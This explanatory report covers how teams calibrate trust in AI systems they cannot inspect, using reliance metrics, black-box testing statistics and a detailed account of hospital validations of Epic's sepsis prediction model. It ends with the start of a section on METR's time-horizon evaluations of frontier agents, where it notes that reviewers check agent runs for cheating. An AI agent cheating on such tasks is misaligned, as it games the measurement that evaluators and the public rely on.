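# How teams decide how far to trust an AI system they did not build and cannot fully inspect

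## What it means to calibrate trust in someone else's AI system

Trust calibration means matching people's trust in a machine to how well the machine does a particular job. Psychologists and engineers developed the idea for autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to decision-support systems, which gather information or recommend an action while a human formally decides. Examples include a hospital alarm that flags a deteriorating patient and a military program that proposes targets to a headquarters staff.

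The people who act on an AI system's outputs often did not build it and cannot fully inspect it. For them, it is an external AI system. The relying team is the group of people who decide together what to do with each output. The supplier is the company or government that built the system and controls what others may know about it. The relying team has to judge how much weight to give each output, but the supplier holds most of the evidence for that judgement and may also be trying to sell the team a licence.

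### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research from psychology, sociology and engineering and defined trust in a way that later authors still repeat. They describe it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable to a bad one. A team that trusts an AI system expects it to do a given task well enough for the team to depend on it. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. A nurse can act on an alarm at once, examine the patient first, or silence it. A colleague can see which she does, but a researcher has to ask about her trust or infer it.

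Trustworthiness is mostly a property of the system. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) set out the definitions from three workshops of computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers. They write that, in the technical sense, a system is trustworthy to the degree that it operates according to its specifications, which a tester can measure. They add that trustworthiness also depends on the setting and on who is trusting the system. For example, a specification that suits one hospital may not cover most of another hospital's patients.

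In Lee and See's account, what people know and have experienced shapes their beliefs about a machine, and those beliefs shape their attitude of trust. Trust leads to an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this, as when an operator trusts a controller but has no time to switch it on, or finds that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also influence people. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give a human example of reliance without trust, in which a client does not trust a bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best decision available.

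High usage does not show managers that staff trust a system, since a protocol may require staff to respond to it. High trust reported in a survey also does not show that staff have stopped checking the system. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures while its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Much of the research still blurs the line between trust and reliance. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) use observed reliance as a stand-in for trust, reasoning that nobody has a definite measure of trust itself. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where participants are free to take or leave the advice, but it is a poor shortcut in a workplace, where orders and deadlines also affect whether people follow it.

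### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The standard names for the ways reliance goes wrong appear in a 1997 survey of automation research by Parasuraman and Riley. They called overreliance on a machine misuse and the neglect of a useful machine disuse. They also defined abuse as automating a job without regard for the effects on the people who remain in it, and argued that it promotes both misuse and disuse. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the gains these could have brought.

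Misuse and disuse are patterns in how people treat a machine. The matching errors on a single output are overreliance, following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance, rejecting it when it is right. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this bias has led to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Someone who follows a wrong recommendation after checking it as well as time and information allowed has not shown automation bias.

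Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which they attribute to designers who ignore how rare a condition is when they set the alarm threshold. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a dangerous condition, and an alarm sounds for 9 of them and for 99 of the 990 others. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are correct, or one in twelve. Staff who learn to ignore the alarm are responding reasonably to experience, even if they seem stubborn, but they also miss the nine patients it correctly identified.

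### Why trust has to follow the task

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. They call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Tielman and colleagues would reserve "distrust" for an active belief that the other party may act against one's interests, so a team that has never seen a system work neither trusts nor distrusts it. Calibrated trust matches how well the system performs on the particular task and in the particular conditions.

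Lee and See distinguish three ways trust can be particular. Trust has good resolution when a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and poor resolution when a person trusts an excellent machine and a mediocre one about equally. It has functional specificity when it attaches to individual functions and modes of a machine rather than to the whole. It has temporal specificity when it changes with the situation rather than reflecting only a long-run average.

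Suppose a system that identifies vehicles in aerial images is right 95% of the time on daytime images and 55% of the time on nighttime ones. If three-quarters of the test images are daytime ones, its overall accuracy is 85%. A team that bases its trust on that figure will trust the system too little by day and far too much at night. No single level of trust suits both conditions, so the team needs at least two levels and a way of knowing which one applies.

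Operators tend to apply one judgement to everything that looks like part of the same system, which *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) calls the system-wide trust effect. In a drone-supervision simulation the paper describes, participants who knew that one of four automated image recognisers was faulty trusted the three perfect ones less, and checked them more often, than participants whose four recognisers were all perfect. Similarly, a software team that catches its coding assistant inventing a function may stop using it for the translation work it does well.

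Well-calibrated trust can also become wrong within months as conditions change, even if nobody has changed the software. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, points to situations that no longer resemble those in which a system was trained.

Differentiating trust in this way takes time and attention, and Tielman and colleagues leave open in which settings it is worth the effort. The National Academies committee notes that relying on an AI that performs worse than a human can make sense if it frees the human for something more important. A ward with two nurses may reasonably differentiate less than a ward with ten.

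### What changes when the system belongs to someone else

Lee and See sort the information that can support trust into three categories: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and has done. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the current use is one they intended. People who build a system for their own use have access to all of this information. A team relying on an external system often has only black-box access, meaning it can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot examine the internals or the training data.

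Each missing item limits the team's judgement in a different way. Without the training data, the team cannot tell which of its cases differ from those the system was trained on. If the supplier does not share the list of known failures, the team may rediscover them in live use and suffer the consequences. Without the code or the model's internals, the team cannot use an understanding of how the system works to predict when it would fail. The team knows the system's purpose only from the supplier's description, which is also used to sell it. That leaves performance as the basis for trust, and Lee and See warn that trust with only one basis is apt to be volatile. They cite research on close relationships in which trust based on an understanding of the other party's motives proved less fragile than trust based on reliable behaviour alone. One visible error can therefore undo the team's confidence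 in a system that still performs as well as before, because the team has no other basis for trusting it.

The supplier can also change the system after the team has tested it. If the supplier hosts the software, it can replace the model without changing the interface, and the team's test results then describe a product it no longer uses. Tielman and colleagues list calibrating trust in an AI that keeps evolving as one of the field's open problems. A contract can address part of this problem by giving the team notice of updates, a version number on every output, and time to repeat the tests before a new version goes live.

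Calibrating trust also means considering the supplier's interests. Much of the research on appropriate reliance assumes that people who seek advice from an AI can design it around their own goals. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) argue this in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, where they contrast AI with a bank, which has a stake in whether clients follow its advice. A team relying on an external system cannot do this, so it is in the same position as the bank's client. In a 2023 paper, Schemmer and colleagues add that a designer whose goals differ from the user's often has no interest in helping the user question the advice.

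Even a supplier acting in good faith can have interests that differ from its customers'. A supplier that earns money for each use gains when customers accept more outputs. One that fears blame for missed cases may set an alarm to sound too readily, because somebody else's staff must deal with the false alarms. The National Academies committee observes that most research on trust in teams and in automation assumes a shared goal, and asks that people examine this assumption. The committee is concerned with conflicts within military organisations, but there is at least as much reason to examine the assumption in a commercial relationship.

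### The system, the supplier and the colleagues who operate it

When a planner says she trusts "the system", she may mean the software, the company behind it, or the analyst who runs it and sends her the results. Each kind of trust requires different evidence, and one can be justified when another is not.

To decide how far to trust the system, a team needs test results from tasks and conditions like its own. Trust in the supplier depends on whether it discloses failures and announces changes, and on what it did the last time a customer reported a serious error. Tielman and colleagues describe contractual trust, the belief that the other party will keep to a specific agreement, which in the case of AI is the developer's obligation. This suits a team relying on someone else's system because the team can write terms and check whether the supplier keeps them, but cannot check the supplier's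 intentions. Trust in the colleagues who operate the system depends on their training, their workload, and whether they check outputs before passing them on.

Research on human organisations supports distinguishing trust in a company from trust in its products. Lee and See cite work that found that trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depends on perceived support and justice. They also report no reliable relationship between people's general trust and their trust in a specific partner. So a good opinion of a company is weak evidence about how far to trust one of its products on a particular task.

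In practice, trust in an AI system and trust in the people around it affect each other. Tielman and colleagues ask whether researchers can separate trust in an AI from trust in the people behind it, and name two influences they consider under-studied, the reputation of the large technology companies and the standing of the manager who brought the system in. The most trouble arises when colleagues pass on a system's output. Suppose the analyst copies a location from the system's output into a message and the planner, who has worked with him for years, acts on it. Her trust in him is well founded, but it rests on his own judgement, which he didn't use this time. Unless he marks which statements came from the system and which of those he checked, she cannot calibrate her trust. The National Academies committee extends this point to whole teams, saying that to trust another team, people need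 to understand what its AI can do and how that AI influences its members.

National differences in trust can complicate cooperation between allied forces. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trust AI, compared with 25% in the United States. They warn that coordination in a multinational operation could suffer if commanders from some allied countries are more reluctant than others to use AI-enabled systems. A general attitude toward AI, whether trusting or distrustful, is not calibrated to any particular task.

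### Measuring whether a team relies on the right outputs

Ideally, a team would follow every correct output and reject every wrong one. To measure how close a team comes, Schemmer and colleagues have each person answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They compute two rates using only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, because when the two agree, the person has nothing to choose between.

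Relative AI reliance, or the switching rate, is how often a team switches to the AI's answer when the team was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance, or the resisting rate, is how often a team keeps its own answer when it was initially right and the AI was wrong. A low switching rate means underreliance, and a low resisting rate means overreliance. A team can have both problems at once, so a single scale from "too little" to "too much" reliance is inadequate.

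Suppose a team and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and someone later establishes the right answers:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Team right | 56 | 14 |
| Team wrong | 24 | 6 |

The team gets 70 cases right on its own, and the AI gets 80. Both are right in 56 cases, only the AI is right in 24, and only the team is right in 14. With only two possible answers, the team and the AI agree whenever both are wrong, so they disagree in 24 + 14 = 38 cases. If the team changes its mind only when the AI disagrees, its final score is 56, plus 24 times its switching rate when the AI is right, plus 14 times its resisting rate when the AI is wrong.

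| What the team does | Switches to a correct AI | Resists a wrong AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 of 24 | 14 of 14 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin at each disagreement | 12 of 24 | 7 of 14 | 75 (on average) |
| Always follows the AI | 24 of 24 | 0 of 14 | 80 |
| Switches at 75%, resists at 50% | 18 of 24 | 7 of 14 | 81 |
| Discriminates perfectly | 24 of 24 | 14 of 14 | 94 |

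A team that cannot tell good advice from bad scores between 70 and 80, depending on how often it follows the AI, and does best by always following it. Schemmer and colleagues state the general rule that if the AI's errors are random, with no pattern a person could learn to spot, people should always follow the better performer. Judging case by case helps only if the errors are systematic and the judgement is fairly good. To do better than always following the AI, a team that switches to the AI's answer in 75% of the cases where it should must also keep its own answer in more than 43% of the cases where it should. If it switches in fewer than 10 of the 24 cases where it should, it scores below 80 even if it never switches wrongly.

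The formulas of Schoeffer and colleagues give the same result more directly. The final accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the correct overrides, minus the wrong ones. Here the team overrides the AI correctly 7 times and wrongly 6 times, so it gets one more case right than the AI alone. Human oversight improves accuracy only when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones, and Schoeffer and colleagues report that people in experiments often cannot tell the two apart.

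Accuracy alone would hide this. A score of 81 could also come from a team that switched in all 24 cases and resisted in just 1 of 14, or from one that resisted in all 14 and switched in 11 of 24. The first team defers to the AI almost every time, while the second rejects more than half of the good advice it could use, so they need opposite remedies. The example team's 19 mistakes also differ in kind: in 6 cases neither party had the right answer, in 6 the team refused good advice, and in 7 it gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues consider the last kind ethically different, because those mistakes would not have happened without the AI.

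The ceiling for a team that scores 70 and an AI that scores 80 depends on how much their errors overlap. The table's figure of 94 assumes that they err independently, so both are right on 56% of cases (70% of 80). If the team were right only where the AI was also right, the ceiling would be 80 and discrimination would gain nothing over always following the AI. If they were never wrong together, the ceiling would be 100. The National Academies committee notes more generally that calibration does not matter when the performance of the person and that of the machine are highly correlated. This is perhaps the best argument for local validation, in which a team tests the system on its own cases, because a supplier's published accuracy figures cannot show how the system's errors overlap with those of a team the supplier has never measured.

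Both rates require people to answer before they see the AI's output, but Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no such step, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. The rates also require many cases. A resisting rate of 7 out of 14 has a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 77%, so 100 cases are too few to establish that this team does better than always following the AI.

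A deeper objection is that these rates judge decisions in hindsight. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical grounding. In the worked example, the AI is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%. A team with no further information should follow it every time, but its resisting rate would then be zero, the worst possible score. A low rate may therefore result from carelessness or from a lack of information, and trying harder fixes only carelessness. The rates are still useful as long as readers also consider what the team could have known at the time.

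### What black-box testing can establish

A team can run a useful test with only black-box access. It collects cases for which it knows the right answer, submits them, and counts the failures. Deciding what to conclude from zero failures is the hard part.

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that the system passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no failures. This rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

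A run of 300 tests without a failure shows that a system's failure rate is below about 1%, and a run of 30 shows only that it is below about 10%. A single failure among the 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a team would need 30,000 tests without a failure, and few hospitals or headquarters could assemble that many cases with known answers. Even 300 clean tests do not rule out nearly 500 failures a year on a system that handles 50,000 cases in that time.

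The calculation holds only for independent cases drawn from the same mix as the team's real work. Three hundred images taken from twenty flights count as closer to twenty tests than to three hundred, because whatever confuses the system in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. If 30 of the 300 images show night scenes, the bound for night scenes is 10%, regardless of the total. Lee and See use "temporal specificity" for trust that changes with the situation, and here that requires enough test cases for each situation. The bound does not apply to inputs an opponent chooses to deceive the system, because they are not drawn from the team's mix. It also does not carry over to a new version of the software. After an update, the team has no clean tests of the new version unless it kept the cases and can run them again.

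A team can learn where not to trust a system by testing it on deliberately difficult cases, such as the oddest patients in its files or the worst weather in its archive. This finds failures much sooner than random sampling does. However, the team cannot estimate the system's overall failure rate from these cases, and pooling them with ordinary cases distorts the estimate that the ordinary cases alone would have given.

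## Hospitals that tested a supplier's sepsis alarm for themselves

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report about 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis a year in the United States and cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Staff can easily miss early sepsis because its signs, such as a fast heart rate or shortness of breath, have many other causes. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want a program that monitors every patient's record for sepsis, and many US hospitals got one from the company that already supplied their records software.

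That company, Epic Systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a patient's risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and when a score reaches it, an alert in the record prompts the nurse or doctor to consider sepsis. They may examine the patient, order a blood culture, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert. By 2021, 170 Epic customers with hundreds of hospitals between them used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

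### What Epic told its customers

Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic kept its accuracy figures on a website for customers.

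Epic denies that the model was opaque. It told MedCity News that hospital administrators could see the full mathematical formula and the inputs (*Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find*, 2021). A hospital can use the formula to work out why one patient scored 7 and another scored 5, but only local validation can show how many of its own septic patients will score above 6, because that depends on who its patients are and on what its staff record and when.

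### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) described their study as the first independent validation of the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a hospitalisation as septic if it met federal surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. They set the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range.

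The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's figures. The counts they published give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of septic patients for whom the alarm sounds, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of other patients for whom it stays silent, here 83%. Prevalence is how common the condition is, here 6.6%. These three numbers determine the share of alerts that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value:

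correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For every 1,000 hospitalisations at Michigan, about 66 patients had sepsis. The alarm sounded for 22 of them and for 159 (17%) of the other 934, so 22 of 181 alerts, or 12%, were correct. Because patients without sepsis outnumber septic ones fourteen to one, even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones. If the model had caught every septic patient with the same specificity, only 29% of its alerts would have been correct. On a ward where 2% of patients had sepsis, the Michigan sensitivity and specificity would make only 4% of alerts correct.

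Some of the other figures are easy to misread. Of the Michigan patients who had no alert, 95% were free of sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% of all patients who were free of it. At a threshold of 6, the model classified 80% of hospitalisations correctly, not 63%, as MedCity News reported after misreading the AUC of 0.63. A program that never sounded an alarm would have been correct for 93% of them.

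Learning to ignore such an alarm is called alert fatigue. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that if Michigan's clinicians had reassessed patients every time the score exceeded 6, they would have evaluated 109 patients to find each one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours. In a podcast interview quoted by MedCity News, Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. The software flagged him for possible sepsis two or three times a day, and the nurses worried that they were failing him.

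*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* states that the University of Michigan had already paused the alerts in April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, after nurses reported too many of them. The virus had changed the mix of patients that the same software was monitoring.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected to the threshold of 6 used at Michigan. The company told Jercich, for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher value. A higher threshold does reduce false alarms. In an Epic report that Aquino cites, 16% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40. But a higher threshold also misses more septic patients, and the model already missed 67% of them at Michigan. The choice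 of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC of 0.63, which covers every possible threshold.

Epic also said that the researchers had skipped the analysis and tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. This criticism is partly fair, but hospitals could tune little in the first version. They could change the threshold and decide who received the alert, but they could not retrain the model on their own patients because its coefficients were fixed.

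Epic's best argument was that its model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, and would likely have identified them in live use. They make up 7% of the septic patients at Michigan. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each patient who might have benefited. Because the study was retrospective, nobody knows how many of the 183 would have been treated sooner. Making 38 quick checks for one earlier treatment may be worthwhile if the hospital can do so without taking nurses away from patients already known to be ill.

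### How the definition of sepsis changes the score

Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes. Andrew Wong told MedCity News that such a model learns to identify patients a hospital will bill for sepsis rather than those who develop it clinically. His co-author Karandeep Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic and the researchers differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

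Dutta and colleagues measured how much this matters by running a later version of the model on 198,494 encounters in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They scored the same predictions against three definitions. The last two columns use thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition and main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Correct alerts | Median warning |
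|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (clinical research) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, but a larger share of its alerts is correct under Sepsis-3 because more patients meet that definition. A supplier could honestly quote any of these rows. To compare its own result with a published one, a hospital has to use the same definition.

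### Whether the alarm comes before the doctor's suspicion

An alert helps only if it reaches staff before they have recognised the problem. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order partly reflects the doctor's judgement. Counting such predictions makes a model look accurate even though it adds little to what staff already know.

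Kamran and colleagues tested for this at Michigan in 2024. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports that they found an AUC of 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, once they removed predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning. When they kept only predictions from before a blood culture order, septic patients got a higher score than patients without sepsis just 53% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024).

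Other hospitals also found that the alarm came late. In a five-hospital study that TechTarget reported, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher, more accurate thresholds. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters in two county emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes. An Epic spokesperson had told TechTarget that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did. Some patients may well have had that much warning, but four hours is the best case, and ward staff need to know how much warning they will typically get.

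### Studies that found a benefit

Some evidence favors the first version. Epic pointed to a preprint in which University of Colorado Health researchers found the model more accurate than the warning score they were using. Dutta and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, who compared deaths before and after a hospital switched on the alerts and reported 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis. The model's AUC in that study was 0.83, in line with Epic's figures, but the researchers identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, much as Epic had.

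Dutta and colleagues doubt the mortality result. If an alarm makes staff look harder for sepsis, they will diagnose milder cases that they would once have missed. Mortality among diagnosed patients then falls even if the alarm saves nobody.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. At MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients flagged by the model to have their alert either sent to both the doctor and an emergency pharmacist or hidden from everyone. Patients whose alerts were sent received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial took place in one emergency department, and the pharmacist may have contributed as much as the score. Still, it shows that a mediocre predictor can help when a hospital assigns someone to act on it.

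### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the first version's statistical method with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of septic patients.

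| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Specificity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

This time the hospitals' results were close to the supplier's. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. Three of the four systems matched, nearly matched or exceeded that range, and Michigan was just below it. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant loss before treatment, although the AUC in their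 data fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate order.

The differences between sites matter as much as the improvement. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but a smaller share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis is rarer among its patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients, perhaps far fewer. Wong and colleagues think the model does better with infections that patients have when they arrive than with those they acquire in hospital, and that complicated patients are harder to score. In an earlier study of nine hospitals, the model's first version also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

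Michigan's figures also leave out some of the patients who most needed a warning. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of care if no blood count is available, and the researchers excluded the 30% of Michigan's septic patients who became septic in that window. If the model catches 60% of the rest, it gives a usable warning for about 42% of all septic patients there.

Even the better model produces roughly three to seven false alerts for every correct one when each patient counts once, but nurses experience an alarm that recalculates every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Boston, using the version that Epic ships before any local training. When they used each patient's highest score, the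 AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. An hour-by-hour evaluation gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every correct one. When they simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. They attribute this to early false alarms silencing later alerts just as the patient is becoming septic. Other hospitals have had better hour-by-hour results, but a hospital should still test a muting rule before adopting it.

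Nobody has yet shown that the second version saves lives, because these studies measured only how well it predicts sepsis. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### What US rules require suppliers to disclose

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found in 2026 that Epic's other models also performed worse in outside tests than in Epic's own. US regulators have tried to narrow the gap through disclosure. In December 2023, the federal health technology office issued a rule that, since January 2025, has required companies that sell certified records software to give customers 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include the training data, the intended use, known unsuitable uses, measures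 of accuracy and the schedule for updates.

The rule does not make anyone test a tool on a given hospital's patients. A supplier with no external validation may state that the information is unavailable. In December 2025, the same office proposed removing the requirement as part of wider deregulation. A hospital is therefore safer if it asks for the same facts in its contract.

### How a hospital can run its own test

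The Mass General Brigham study is a good example because the hospitals ran it before deciding whether to use the alarm. They first matched Epic's inputs to the names and units in their own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters, which they kept out of the test. They also settled the definitions of sepsis and checked 35 randomly chosen records by hand to see whether their database queries applied those definitions correctly.

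The next step was a silent trial, in which the model scored every adult patient for five and a half months and the software stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Hiding the scores matters because a live alarm changes what it is supposed to predict. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help to classify the patient as septic. A hospital should also repeat the analysis using only the scores that came before staff first acted.

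Staffing matters as much as statistics when the hospital then chooses a threshold. At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold was 9, which caught 82% of septic patients but flagged 21% of all encounters, or about 250 a day across nine hospitals. If each check took ten minutes, staff would spend about 42 hours a day on them. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which uses 85,160 encounters from NewYork-Presbyterian's hospitals, argues against basing the threshold on predictions alone when staff can respond to only a limited number of alerts. Some hospitals will want different thresholds in different departments. At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold for patients admitted through the emergency department was 18.

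A hospital has to keep measuring the alarm's performance after it goes live. Dutta and colleagues calculated the model's accuracy for each week of their trial and found no decline. A hospital should also count alerts per nurse and the share that staff dismiss, which would have revealed Michigan's trouble in 2020 before anyone complained. A new version needs a new trial and a new threshold. On Epic's first scale the threshold was 6, while on its second it was anywhere from 14 to 37. To test the new version, the hospital can use it to score patients silently while the old one continues to alert staff.

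### Which hospitals can afford it

The main constraint is the number of septic patients, because a hospital needs enough of them to measure sensitivity. To measure a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points either way, it needs about 370 cases. Mass General Brigham as a whole saw that many in less than two weeks. Its two smallest hospitals, which serve remote areas, had 102 between them in the entire trial. One such hospital alone would need more than three years to reach 370, and Epic might well have replaced the model by then.

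Testing an alarm also takes analysts who can query the records and clinicians with time to review charts. In a national survey that Nong and colleagues published in 2025, about two-thirds of US hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had checked accuracy on their own data. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have checked, so those with fewer resources often have to rely on the supplier's claims.

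A small hospital can still learn a lot from a small review. If a nurse and a doctor review 100 alerts and find 13 correct, the true share of correct alerts is probably between 8% and 21%, so staff can expect about four to twelve false alarms for each real one. Reviewing alerts doesn't show which patients the alarm missed. To find them, the hospital can pull the records of everyone it treated for sepsis in the past year and check whether the score crossed the threshold before a doctor ordered the first test. Neighbouring hospitals can pool these reviews if their patients are similar.

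## How outside evaluators test AI models they cannot open

A sepsis alarm does one job, and a hospital can check its alerts against patients whose outcomes it knows. General-purpose AI models write software, search records and draft plans for very different customers, few of whom can test more than a fraction of what a model does. Many look instead to results from outside evaluators, who mostly test frontier models, the most capable available, to judge whether they endanger the public.

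In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model (METR, 2026). It estimated one quantity in three ways and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, but did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs. An agent is a model that has tools and works through a task in many steps.

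To find the lengths, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. There are over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent then attempts each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all. Software scores each run, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

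chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Fitting the curve means finding the h and k that best match the runs.

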